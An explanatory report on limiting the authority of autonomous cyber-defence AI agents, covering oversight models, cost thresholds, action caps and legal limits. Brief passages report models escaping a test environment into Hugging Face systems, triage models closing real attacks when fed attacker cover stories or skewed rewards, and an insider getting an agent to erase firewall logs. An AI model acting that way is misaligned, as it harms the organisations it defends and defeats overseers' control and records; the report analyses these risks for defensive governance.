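# Governing autonomous cyber-defence AI: limits on authority, human oversight and the evidence from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

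## What an autonomous cyber-defence system does and why its authority needs limits

In autonomous cyber defence, software chooses and carries out defensive actions without a person approving each one. It can rewrite a few lines of faulty code, block an internet address, disable a user's account or cut a computer off from its network. Security products have done some of this automatically for many years. AI agents, which are newer, plan a series of steps and act through tools such as a code editor, a firewall (which filters network traffic) or an identity system (which controls who may log in).

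An agent can do only what its permissions allow, so someone has to decide which permissions it gets. An authority limit is a stated bound on what the system may do, to which machines, how often and under what conditions. A company might let an agent isolate up to five office laptops an hour but forbid it to touch the payroll servers. How tight the limit should be depends on the work the agent does and on what happens when it makes a mistake.

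### Two kinds of work

An autonomous cyber-defence system does some of its work before any attack, by looking for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Most software contains them, and one that the software's developers do not know about is called a zero-day. The system can read the source code, or it can use fuzzing, which means running the program on very many generated inputs and recording which ones make it fail. An input that makes the flawed program misbehave is called a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can run it again to confirm that the flaw is real.

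The system then writes a patch and checks it. A validated patch compiles, stops the known PoV and passes the project's tests. A correct patch must also remove the cause of the flaw and leave the program's intended behaviour unchanged. A patch that rejects only the one offending input can pass every check even though a slightly different input still triggers the flaw.

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that handles software flaws without human help, from finding them to patching them. Seven of these systems competed in Las Vegas in August 2016 in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which was won by a system named Mayhem. DARPA (2016), the research agency of the US defence department, billed the event as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. For more than eight hours, the systems attacked one another and patched custom-written software that nobody had analysed before, sometimes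 within seconds. DARPA returned to the idea with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025.

The rest of the work takes place on a live network, where an attacker is trying to get in or is already inside. The system has to detect the attack and then take a containment action, meaning a step that limits the attack, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, has announced a national system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes plans for "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time.

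Whoever grants the authority has to consider patching and containment differently. An agent can write and test a patch on a copy of the code, and nothing changes for users until someone releases it. This allows time for review, though the flaw stays open a little longer. Containment takes effect at once on a machine that somebody is probably using, and how quickly it must happen depends on how fast the attacker moves.

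### One intrusion through the defender's cycle

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a test that illustrates live cyber defence well. CISA's red team, testers who attack with the owner's permission, targeted a government services body and a water utility at the same time and with the same methods. Human staff defended both, which makes it easier to see what an agent would have to take over. Their task had four steps: observe, infer, choose and act.

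At the water utility, three employees clicked malicious links, and the testers' program started on their workstations. Each time, detection software raised a medium-severity alert, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The alerts were fairly weak evidence of an attack, because an unfamiliar program may belong to an attacker or to an administrator fixing a printer. To tell which, a defender would normally check what launched the program, what it tried to connect to, and whether it had appeared on other machines. An alarm with no attack or flaw behind it is a false positive, and so is an action that someone takes on such an alarm.

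The defender can then keep watching, stop the program, disable the employee's account or isolate the workstation. Watching yields more information but gives the attacker more time. Isolation cuts the attacker's connection but also stops the employee's work. The utility's staff chose isolation and carried it out after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the testers' initial access.

The cycle then began again because the testers changed their approach. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the testers eventually took over the entire Windows domain, the central directory of accounts and computers, at both organisations. Fast containment at the utility had blocked one way in but did not prevent the takeover.

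The government body did worse. Its detection software also raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. IntelFusions adds that the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. CISA partly blamed the false alarms and partly the separation between the security teams and the people who owned the affected systems. Software that sorts alerts quickly might well have helped with the false alarms, but it would probably have done little about the separation, since an agent without information about who owns a server or what the server is for would face much the same problem as the analysts did.

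### What an agent adds to fixed rules

Organisations automated parts of this cycle long before they had agents. Their security teams write playbooks, which are lists of rules of the form "if this alert appears, take that action", and an orchestration platform carries them out. A playbook that isolates any workstation with a high-severity alert would have done nothing at the water utility, because all three alerts were of medium severity. With the threshold set to medium, it would have isolated all three machines within seconds. At an organisation as noisy as the government body, the same setting could have cut staff off from their work all day.

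An agent can use more than the label on the alert. It can look up the email that carried the link, find that a second employee received the same one, and note that the program is trying to reach an address nobody in the company has contacted before. It can then choose to isolate one machine and reset the password for another. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes traditional automation, which executes actions that people approved beforehand, from an agentic system, which evaluates the context and chooses among several permitted responses. Under this definition, a rule that isolates machines automatically is not agentic, however fast it runs, and neither is a platform that waits for a person's confirmation. The paper describes the agentic cycle as "sense, think, act, learn". In the last step, the system uses the results of earlier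 actions to adjust its later assessments.

Yazdinejad and colleagues' main example is an electricity substation. A defence system monitors the control traffic and detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Within milliseconds it isolates the affected part of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. The scenario is stylised, and the millisecond figure fits a small trained detector better than a language model, which usually needs seconds or longer for each step of a plan. But the limit on the system's authority is realistic. They explain that in current practice operators would typically confine such a system to the network and forbid it to change the relays' protection logic or switch physical equipment without human authorisation.

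According to the same paper, most real deployments in July 2026, especially in critical infrastructure, operated under tight rules and human oversight, with some adaptive elements being introduced. It described fully agentic defence as "largely conceptual or early stage". Governments are now trying the technology on their own networks. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, covers tests of frontier models in public-sector cyber defence.

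The freedom to choose actions makes an agent useful, but it also makes the agent harder to review in advance. A reviewer can read a playbook and see every action it will take and what triggers each one. With an agent, the reviewer can see which actions are permitted but cannot list the situations in which the agent will choose each one. The person who would once have approved the action now approves the boundaries, perhaps months earlier and without knowing the case. If those boundaries are vague, in effect nobody has decided whether the agent should take the action.

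### Where the person stands

People can still take part while the system runs. The usual terms describe their position relative to "the loop", the cycle of observing, inferring, choosing and acting. The NCSC used these terms in guidance issued in August 2026, according to DIGIT.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. At the water utility, the agent would propose isolating the workstation and wait for an analyst to agree. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the workstation by itself while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. With a human out of the loop, the agent isolates the workstation while nobody is watching, and a person may read the record later or not at all.

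Only the second and third arrangements are autonomous under the definition given at the start. One system can also combine all three, acting freely when it blocks a known malicious address, under observation when it isolates a laptop, and only with approval when it shuts down a server. Saying that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which actions this covers. The labels also do not indicate whether the person has enough time and information to disagree. An analyst who has to approve four hundred requests in a shift is formally in the loop but may not have time to assess each one.

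The NCSC advises organisations to first assess how much autonomy, if any, a system needs, and to keep human oversight for higher-risk activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### The pressure for speed and the cost of a mistake

The main reason to let cyber-defence software act alone is that waiting for a person can give an attacker time to do damage. The case for autonomy therefore rests largely on what attackers can now do with AI. The most striking recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a much better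 protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The Zero Energy network imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, and automated protection software on its computers. Its builders did not plant an attack route. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's domains, and had to recover the stored form of the research domain's administrator password. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

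Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a similar real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which are meant to block such requests in public use. The protection software ran, but no security team, human or AI, responded to anything. A setup error in the router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, Zorz notes AISI's view that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

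Fifteen hours is a long time compared with the two to twenty minutes that the water utility's staff needed, so the test does not prove that defence must happen in milliseconds. An alert team might have noticed the intruder many times over, but the test included no team, so it cannot confirm this. The price is more worrying than the speed. At $168 a run, $10,000 buys about sixty attempts, which can run simultaneously, at night and against sixty different companies, and few organisations can add analysts at that rate.

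Outside the laboratory, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The article reports that these attacks are faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This somewhat weakens the case for autonomy, because the long-established remedies for those weaknesses still work. But because the attacks are faster and more persistent, a slow response to a familiar attack does more harm than before.

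A defender cannot simply copy the attacker's methods, because a defending agent's mistakes can damage the systems it is supposed to protect. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon gives the example of a bad patch that takes down the remote-access service staff rely on. When an attacking agent makes a mistake, its owner has usually lost a few dollars and can try again.

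Suppose, as an invented but plausible example, that a network produces 1,000 alerts a day, of which 2 are real attacks. An agent recognises both but misjudges 1 per cent of the harmless alerts. It will then isolate 2 compromised machines and about 10 healthy ones, so roughly five out of six of its actions hit the wrong target, even though it judges 99 per cent of alerts correctly. Isolating 10 healthy machines may be acceptable to stop two attacks if they are office laptops, but probably not if one of them runs a hospital's admissions desk or a utility's pumps. Speed makes this worse because an analyst who makes ten mistakes in a row will generally hear about the first before making the last, while an agent can make all ten in the same minute.

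Anyone who approves an autonomous cyber-defence system needs to know what it may do alone, how people can keep control of it when it acts faster than they can follow, and what anyone has demonstrated, under which conditions, to justify giving it that authority.

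## Sorting defensive actions by the cost of a mistake

An agent can reasonably act alone when a wrong action would do little harm compared with the damage an attacker could do while a person decides. Isolating an office laptop usually meets that test, but cutting off the server that everyone logs in through usually does not, even when the evidence of an attack is just as good. Permission to "respond to threats" covers both actions, so it is too broad to limit the agent's authority. Whoever grants authority has to assess each possible action separately.

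### Starting from the defender's constraints

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) is a blog post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. It begins with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker mostly needs technical knowledge, such as whether an exploit exists for a particular flaw. A defender's problems are largely organisational. For example, a new firewall rule may stop an intruder but also break the billing system, and somebody has to weigh the two and answer for the result.

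Attackers also find out quickly whether an exploit has worked, and Martin reports Chismon's view that automated tools handle such clear signals well. Defenders often don't get a clear signal. If an agent isolates a laptop and the alerts stop, it may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Chismon wrote that an outage caused by a clumsy defender would look to some board members much like the work of an intruder, though they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

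*NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Chismon's advice to stop imitating attackers' use of agents and to consider the constraints explicitly. In practice, this means automating the lowest-risk actions first. One of these is summarising threat intelligence (reports on what attackers are doing) for human analysts. Searching for flaws is also fairly safe, because organisations generally test applications before they go live and hand the findings to developers. The post lists five criteria for judging other actions: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

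Chismon concedes that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and wants organisations to keep improving their security in traditional ways in the meantime. That assessment is fair for an agent that chooses among many actions on a live network, but it is probably too pessimistic about actions that are already routine, such as blocking a known malicious address.

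### What makes a mistake expensive

Reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the action and how long that takes. Reviewers learn more by asking how long the last reversal took than by asking whether an undo button exists. Re-enabling an account takes a minute, but by then a nurse may have been unable to open a patient's record for an hour. Restoring a database from a backup can destroy everything staff entered since the backup. An action can also block its own reversal. If the agent isolates a laptop so thoroughly that the help desk cannot reach it, someone has to walk over with a cable.

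Reach is the number of machines and people an action affects, which can be far larger than the number of machines it touches directly. Blocking one internet address may cut off hundreds of unrelated websites that share it. The people affected may also be outside the organisation. *Checkmate, cyber security?*, a position paper by Bosch, Fransen and colleagues from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes an imagined autonomous system that protects an energy company. The system compares possible responses by their effects on the company's own processes, its suppliers and its clients. The paper acknowledges that these effects are hard to model because companies' IT systems are increasingly interconnected. Acting on a machine that somebody else owns also raises a legal question, however minor the action is.

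The remaining criteria are how much damage is done while a person decides and how good the evidence is. An intruder copying customer records does harm every minute, while a flaw no attacker knows about may do none for weeks. Bosch and colleagues point out that an anomaly alone is not enough evidence, and that the system must confirm it is an attack before acting.

The table applies these criteria to eight actions at an ordinary company with an analyst on call. The last column is a judgement, and a hospital or bank might well decide some rows differently.

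| Action | Time to undo | Who suffers if it is wrong | Damage while a person decides | Usual evidence | Sensible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a log source | Minutes | Almost nobody; storage costs rise | Small, though missed events stay unrecorded | Hardly any needed | Alone |
| Close an alert as harmless | Seconds, if anyone looks again | Nobody at first; possibly everyone later | None, apart from the analyst's time | Partly text that the attacker wrote | Alone for low-risk alerts only; a person checks samples |
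| Block an outside address | Seconds | Staff and customers who use any site there | Moderate | Good, if the address is on a vetted list | Alone; the block expires by itself |
| Isolate an office laptop | Minutes | One employee | High, because the attacker can move to other machines | Mixed | Alone up to a cap, with a person watching |
| Disable an account | Minutes | One employee, in every service at once | High | Mixed; travel or a new phone can resemble theft | Alone for ordinary staff; approval for administrators |
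| Patch an internet-facing service | Minutes, if the old version is ready to run | All its users, including customers | Low until an exploit circulates, then high | Tests cover the known flaw better than side effects | Alone only where staff have rehearsed a quick rollback |
| Shut down a production server | Minutes to hours; unfinished transactions may be lost | Customers and partner companies | Depends on what the attacker can reach | Needs to be strong | A person approves |
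| Change industrial controls | Perhaps never, if equipment breaks | Workers and the public | Possibly severe | A faulty sensor can resemble an attack | Forbidden to the agent |

An AI that closes security alerts can hide real attacks, although many organisations would count this among the safest uses of AI. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested it on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Language models that read the alerts removed about 90 per cent of the false ones, but they also closed so many genuine alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks detected by earlier stages were left with no alert. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The policy prevented losses mostly by leaving the model little to decide.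 Under this policy, and with better detection, only 25 of 127 detected attacks depended on the model, and it lost none of them. On three new simulated networks, it lost 4 of 23.

For industrial controls, an organisation's tolerance for risk limits how much it can automate, according to *Keeping critical national infrastructure safe* from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing. Safety, regulation and law all affect that tolerance. An agent forbidden to touch the controls can still do useful work on the surrounding network, as in the substation that Yazdinejad and colleagues describe.

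Official guidance sorts actions along similar lines. Guidance published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) is the August joint release of this guidance, with the Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber-security centres as co-authors. The guidance also calls for a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions", which is hard to apply literally alongside the first rule. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so it needs approval under this requirement but may go ahead autonomously under the first rule. The sensible reading is that approval in advance is enough for small, reversible changes. This fits another passage on the future use of AI to run several response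 playbooks at machine speed while people keep the high-impact decisions.

Two other Australian Signals Directorate documents seem to conflict. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its partners in the other Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), restricts agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". But *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends patching internet-facing services automatically where the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or staff can easily roll it back. The two are compatible only if "low-risk" describes the particular action, including how easily it can be undone, and not the importance of the system.

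### When acting is cheaper than asking

A short calculation can settle how much evidence each action needs. Suppose an alert suggests an attack and the agent can either act now or wait for a person. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the harm done by acting when there is no attack, and D the damage the attacker does during the wait. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly.

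If the agent acts at once and the attack is real, nothing is lost by acting early, since the person would have ordered the same action. If there is no attack, the action costs C. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C. If the agent waits, a real attack costs D and a false alarm costs nothing, so the expected cost of waiting is p × D. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C < p × D, which rearranges to

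p > C / (C + D).

Two cases with illustrative figures show how far the threshold can move. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work and help-desk time, while waiting during a real attack costs $20,000. The threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1 per cent. Wrongly isolating the central login server costs $400,000, because nobody can work until someone restores it, and waiting during a real attack costs $600,000. The threshold is 400,000 / 1,000,000, or 40 per cent.

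Suppose an alert has a 5 per cent chance of being real. On average, acting costs $190 for the laptop and $380,000 for the server, while waiting costs $1,000 and $30,000 respectively. At the same confidence level, action is justified for the laptop but not for the server. A single cut-off such as "act above 90 per cent confidence" is therefore a poor authority limit, and this one would leave many infected laptops connected. *Decision-aware* design is meant to address this problem. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that cost-based thresholds usually stay hidden inside models, so analysts can receive statistically valid confidence scores that do not match the operational risk.

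D covers only the damage done during the wait, so it depends on how quickly a person answers. If the laptop's $20,000 builds up evenly over twenty minutes, an analyst who answers in two minutes reduces D to $2,000 and raises the threshold to about 9 per cent. If the server's $600,000 builds up evenly over an hour, an engineer who answers in six minutes raises that threshold to 87 per cent. The same agent could therefore need approval during the day and have more freedom at night. Real damage builds up less evenly, since an intruder may look around quietly for hours and then encrypt everything in minutes.

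Leaving D out can reverse the decision. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether odd readings in a simulated oilfield came from wear, weather or an attacker. Deferring the decision by six hours had the lowest expected cost in 113 of 144 combinations of assumptions, but the cost model assigned no cost to the delay. Deciding at the time of the alarm became preferable once the hourly damage from an attack in progress reached roughly 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the cost of a missed attack, a threshold the paper acknowledges is low.

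Automatic action also saves only the time a person would have taken to act, so an agent that acts within a second gains little if it first waits for an hourly batch of alerts. In Canale's simulation, the median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds when the system released alerts continuously and 2,330 seconds (about 39 minutes) when it released them hourly.

Defenders can also lower C. If staff can restore the login server in ten minutes instead of an hour, and the cost falls in proportion, C drops to about $67,000 and the threshold drops to 10 per cent. Practising how to undo an action can therefore justify more autonomy than improving the detector would.

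A milder action may also help. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) rates each host's availability from 1 to 5, then applies the full rating as a penalty for shutting down the host's application and half for restricting its network access. Halving C for the login server in this way lowers the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent, provided the restriction stops the attack just as well. If it prevents only half the damage, D halves too and the threshold returns to 40 per cent. D should include only damage the action would prevent. At CISA's water utility, containment blocked one way in but did not prevent the takeover.

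The agent's builder cannot supply these figures, because C depends on what the organisation is willing to tolerate. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* asks boards to accept more brief outages of internet-facing services in exchange for faster patching. Agreeing to this in effect lowers C, while a board that would rather explain a break-in than an outage has raised it, perhaps without noticing.

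If nobody deliberately decides how serious each mistake is, the rewards used in training may determine it. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts using rewards. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it to a person earned 0. Closing a real attack lost 1 point, while sending it to a person earned half a point. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, closing it had the higher expected reward whenever (1 − p) − p > 0.5p, that is, whenever p was below 40 per cent. Few security managers would agree to dismiss an alert with a 39 per cent chance of being a real attack. In all six training runs with these rewards, the share of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack that the model wrongly closed rose from 36 per cent to between 43 and 86 per cent. Canale suspects that the model learned the incentive but could not test this directly.

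### Where the calculation goes wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes, which on paper strengthens the case for autonomy by lowering the threshold for acting without them. Suppose the reviewer for the login server wrongly dismisses a fifth of real attacks, each of which then costs another $2 million, and wrongly approves action on a tenth of false alarms. The expected cost of waiting becomes p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $40,000, and the threshold falls from 40 to about 26 per cent. Relying on this result without measuring the reviewer's error rates would be rash, because a manager who wants more automation could justify it by assuming higher ones.

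Errors that share a cause do more harm. Say a software update makes 500 laptops contact an unfamiliar address, and the agent gives each a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. Every laptop is above the 1 per cent threshold, so the agent isolates all 500. If the cases were independent, about 10 laptops would be compromised and the isolations would be worthwhile. But because the update affected them all, most likely either all the laptops are compromised or none is. Idling 500 people stops whole departments, which might cost $1 million instead of 500 × $200. Even if a real attack on all of them would do $10 million of damage during the wait, the threshold for the group is about 9 per cent, well above the 2 per cent chance of compromise, so isolating all 500 is a mistake even though each isolation is justified on its own.

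The calculation also needs a well-calibrated p, meaning that about one in ten alerts marked "10 per cent" should turn out to be real. Security tools often produce scores that only rank alerts. Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for answering "50 per cent" every time. One method of combining signals scored 0.24 and a tuned one scored 0.10. The small models that Canale fine-tuned were worse, giving a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because all their training examples had that value. An agent relying on that constant 0.9 would isolate the laptop and the login server every time.

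Calibration can also drift after a system has passed its tests. Canale set one malware classifier's threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files, and in one later month it flagged 0.62 per cent. Checking for drift requires knowing which past alerts were real, which is difficult because, as Chismon notes, defence lacks a clear success signal. Someone therefore has to investigate a sample of the agent's actions, including those that nobody complained about.

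Miscalibration matters much less for cheap actions. If the true probability for a laptop is 0.5 per cent and the agent acts because it estimates 1.5 per cent, the mistake costs about $99 on average. If the agent estimates 90 per cent for the login server and the true probability is 20 per cent, acting costs $200,000 more on average than waiting. Poor calibration is therefore a reason to leave expensive actions to people, but only a weak reason to forbid the agent from isolating laptops.

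Bosch and colleagues are much stricter and consider a false-positive rate near zero a precondition for taking the human out of the loop. Under the laptop calculation, up to 99 needless isolations for each justified one would be acceptable. Their condition seems right for a system that handles everything from detection to recovery, where some responses are very expensive, but too strict for a laptop that staff can reconnect in minutes. They are right, though, that employees who repeatedly lose their connection for no reason will look for ways around the system, and that managers may switch it off. C should include those costs as well as the $200.

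An attacker can also manipulate p. People have long been able to lock a colleague out of an account by deliberately entering wrong passwords. An attacker can do something similar on a larger scale to an agent with a 1 per cent threshold. If the attacker sends a thousand employees a harmless file that resembles malware, the agent may disconnect a thousand laptops. Something hostile probably is happening in that case, but the containment itself causes the disruption the attacker wanted.

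Canale tested the opposite manipulation, in which attackers tried to make real attacks look innocent. They wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, for example describing a debugging tool as authorised for an urgent fix. Excluding attacks that each model dismissed without a cover story, the cheaper of two Gemini models closed 22 per cent of cases after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight. The stronger model closed 17 per cent after one attempt, and three further attempts did not raise that figure. If attackers can lower p this easily, they can probably raise it too.

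*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an even more direct abuse, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. No estimate of p would have prevented this, since the insider did not need to fake an attack.

### Caps and bans

The usual response to these problems is to limit the agent's total actions, however confident it is about each one. *ADAPTD* (2026) formalises this for a network divided into subnetworks. Its model penalises compromised subnetworks, firewall changes, lost connections between parts of the business and needless reinstallation of healthy systems, then looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty within a fixed blocking budget.

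If the agent can disconnect at most five laptops an hour, the update that made it misjudge 500 machines disconnects five people in the first hour, at a cost of $1,000. The cap also limits an attacker who provokes false alarms to five disconnections an hour. The cap has to sit outside the agent, in the system that carries out its requests, so that a manipulated agent cannot raise it.

If a real infection spreads to fifty laptops, a cap of five leaves forty-five connected until a person steps in. An attacker could also use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack. Reaching the cap should therefore summon a person immediately, because either the attack is large or the agent is making many mistakes. The cap should also depend on what the machines are used for. Disconnecting five laptops in a sales office is an annoyance, but laptops in an emergency dispatch room should have their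 own, lower limit.

Organisations can raise a cap as they gather evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It gave this advice in a July statement, after OpenAI models under test left their intended environment and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. An organisation could start with a cap of one laptop isolation an hour and raise it after investigators have checked a few hundred isolations.

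For some actions the cap should be zero, whatever p is. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* reports that the Five Eyes guidance calls for explicit "do-not-do" rules. The threshold formula helps explain why. Suppose that wrongly shutting down a chemical process could cost $50 million and that waiting for an operator during a real attack would cost $500,000. The threshold is then 99 per cent. To check that an agent is right that often, the operator would need hundreds of past cases in which the agent was equally confident, and no plant has that many. And if a mistake could injure someone, a security team can't treat C as an ordinary sum of money to trade against downtime.

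A ban can cause harm when the attack is real and nobody answers the phone overnight. This is a reason to pay someone to be on call, and to let the agent take a smaller step in the meantime, such as cutting the connection between the office network and the plant, if engineers have confirmed that the plant runs safely without that connection.

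## Finding where legal authority ends

The calculation in the previous section works only when the organisation that runs the agent also bears the loss from a mistake, C. If the agent isolates the wrong laptop, the company loses its own working hours, and its managers can decide in advance to accept that loss. When the agent acts on someone else's machine, C falls on a person who never agreed to bear it, and the managers cannot agree on that person's behalf. The action therefore needs legal authority before anyone makes the calculation.

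An owner can delegate only the authority the owner has. A company may let an agent wipe the company's laptops, because a manager could order the same thing, but not a customer's laptop. Nobody at the company has the right to wipe a customer's laptop, however strong the evidence of infection.

### Whose machine it is

An organisation's authority is limited even on its own network. Privacy and employment law restrict what it may read in staff messages, and a hospital that alters the software in a medical device may breach the device's conditions of use. Ownership can also be less clear than an inventory suggests. Staff use their own phones for work, and a company that rents a virtual server in the cloud can usually erase it but has no authority over the physical machine it runs on, which may also run other customers' servers.

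A network connection to a supplier or customer gives a company no authority over the machine at the other end. If a payroll supplier's server starts sending malicious files, the company's agent may close the connection at the company's end, refuse the files and cancel any password the company issued to the supplier. The agent may not log in to the supplier's server and delete the malware, even if it holds a working password, because the supplier issued that password for uploading payroll data.

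The supplier can widen this authority by consenting, and firms that run security for other companies depend on such consent. The consent should name the machines, the permitted actions and whether software may choose among those actions without contacting anyone first. A contract that lets a provider "respond to incidents" probably doesn't settle whether software may make that choice if the parties signed it before AI agents existed.

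An agent can also cross a boundary without anyone intending it, for instance because the same login works on another company's network. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists unauthorised action beyond the defended network as one way such agents could do harm. The authority limit should therefore list the machines the agent may act on, rather than cover everything it can reach. What it can reach depends on the network's configuration, which changes weekly and which nobody has agreed to as a limit.

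Attackers mostly work through computers they have already taken over, so defenders seldom find the attacker's own machine, which looks like the easiest target to justify morally. Sality, malware that had spread since 2003, linked its victims' computers into a botnet, a network under one operator's control. Most of the owners did not know this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. A company that struck back at one of these computers would have damaged an earlier victim's property.

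### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in the Windows service that lets one computer request work from another. Within days a second worm, Welchia, was spreading through the same flaw. Judged only by its purpose, Welchia was a defensive tool. It deleted any copy of Blaster it found, then tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its unknown author had set it to expire on 1 January 2004.

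Welchia scanned for new machines so aggressively that its traffic choked networks. Naraine's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003), published while administrators were still cleaning up after Blaster, reported that the worm also used a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software. On the intranet shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps, it brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy announced the next day that it had contained the worm, which had affected only the unclassified part of the network, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). The State Department later found Welchia in the system it used to screen visa applicants. It cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it disinfected the network, according to Internet News' *Welchia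 Hits State Department Computers*.

The Navy had spent about a month testing the patch and was preparing to install it that same week. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the intranet, told Route Fifty that the Navy had erred on the side of caution, which usually works but sometimes doesn't. The Navy was entitled to make that decision, even though in hindsight it waited too long and Route Fifty concluded that organisations should patch quickly. Welchia's author overrode the decision without knowing about the tests or which machines could tolerate a restart. Microsoft also found that the patch did not always install, so some owners suffered the disruption without getting the protection.

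In *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) thought the Navy's experience should end the idea of defensive worms, citing a report that three-quarters of the intranet had become unusable. Better engineering could partly answer this objection. A modern agent could search slowly, test each patch on a copy and avoid hospitals, but it would still have no permission. That such an agent might do more good than harm is an argument for changing the law, but it is not a defence under the current law.

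### What the statutes permit

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not exempt people with good intentions. It makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. The text appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent's sworn request for a warrant. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A "protected computer" is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically anything connected to the internet, including many computers abroad.

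Disabling a stranger's server impairs its availability, and a patch that breaks a program impairs its integrity. The act has no self-defence clause. Its other offences cover unauthorised access and some reckless damage, so an owner who argues that the agent chose the target may still have committed an offence. It is unclear, though, how courts would apply the requirement of intent to someone who only set a broad goal.

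The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly permits a private entity to operate a "defensive measure" on its own information system, or on another non-federal entity's system with that entity's written consent. This permission applies despite any other law. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) covers techniques that detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. It excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner has not consented. In the newer text of the Code, the definition is in section 650, a common list of cyber-security terms.

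The law therefore limits both where a defender applies a measure and what the measure does elsewhere. An agent that sets the company's firewall to block traffic from a stranger's server stays within both limits, even though the stranger can no longer connect. An agent might also hide tracking code in a file for an intruder to steal. The exclusion applies if the code gives the company access to the computer where the file ends up, but it is less certain to apply if the code only reports that computer's address.

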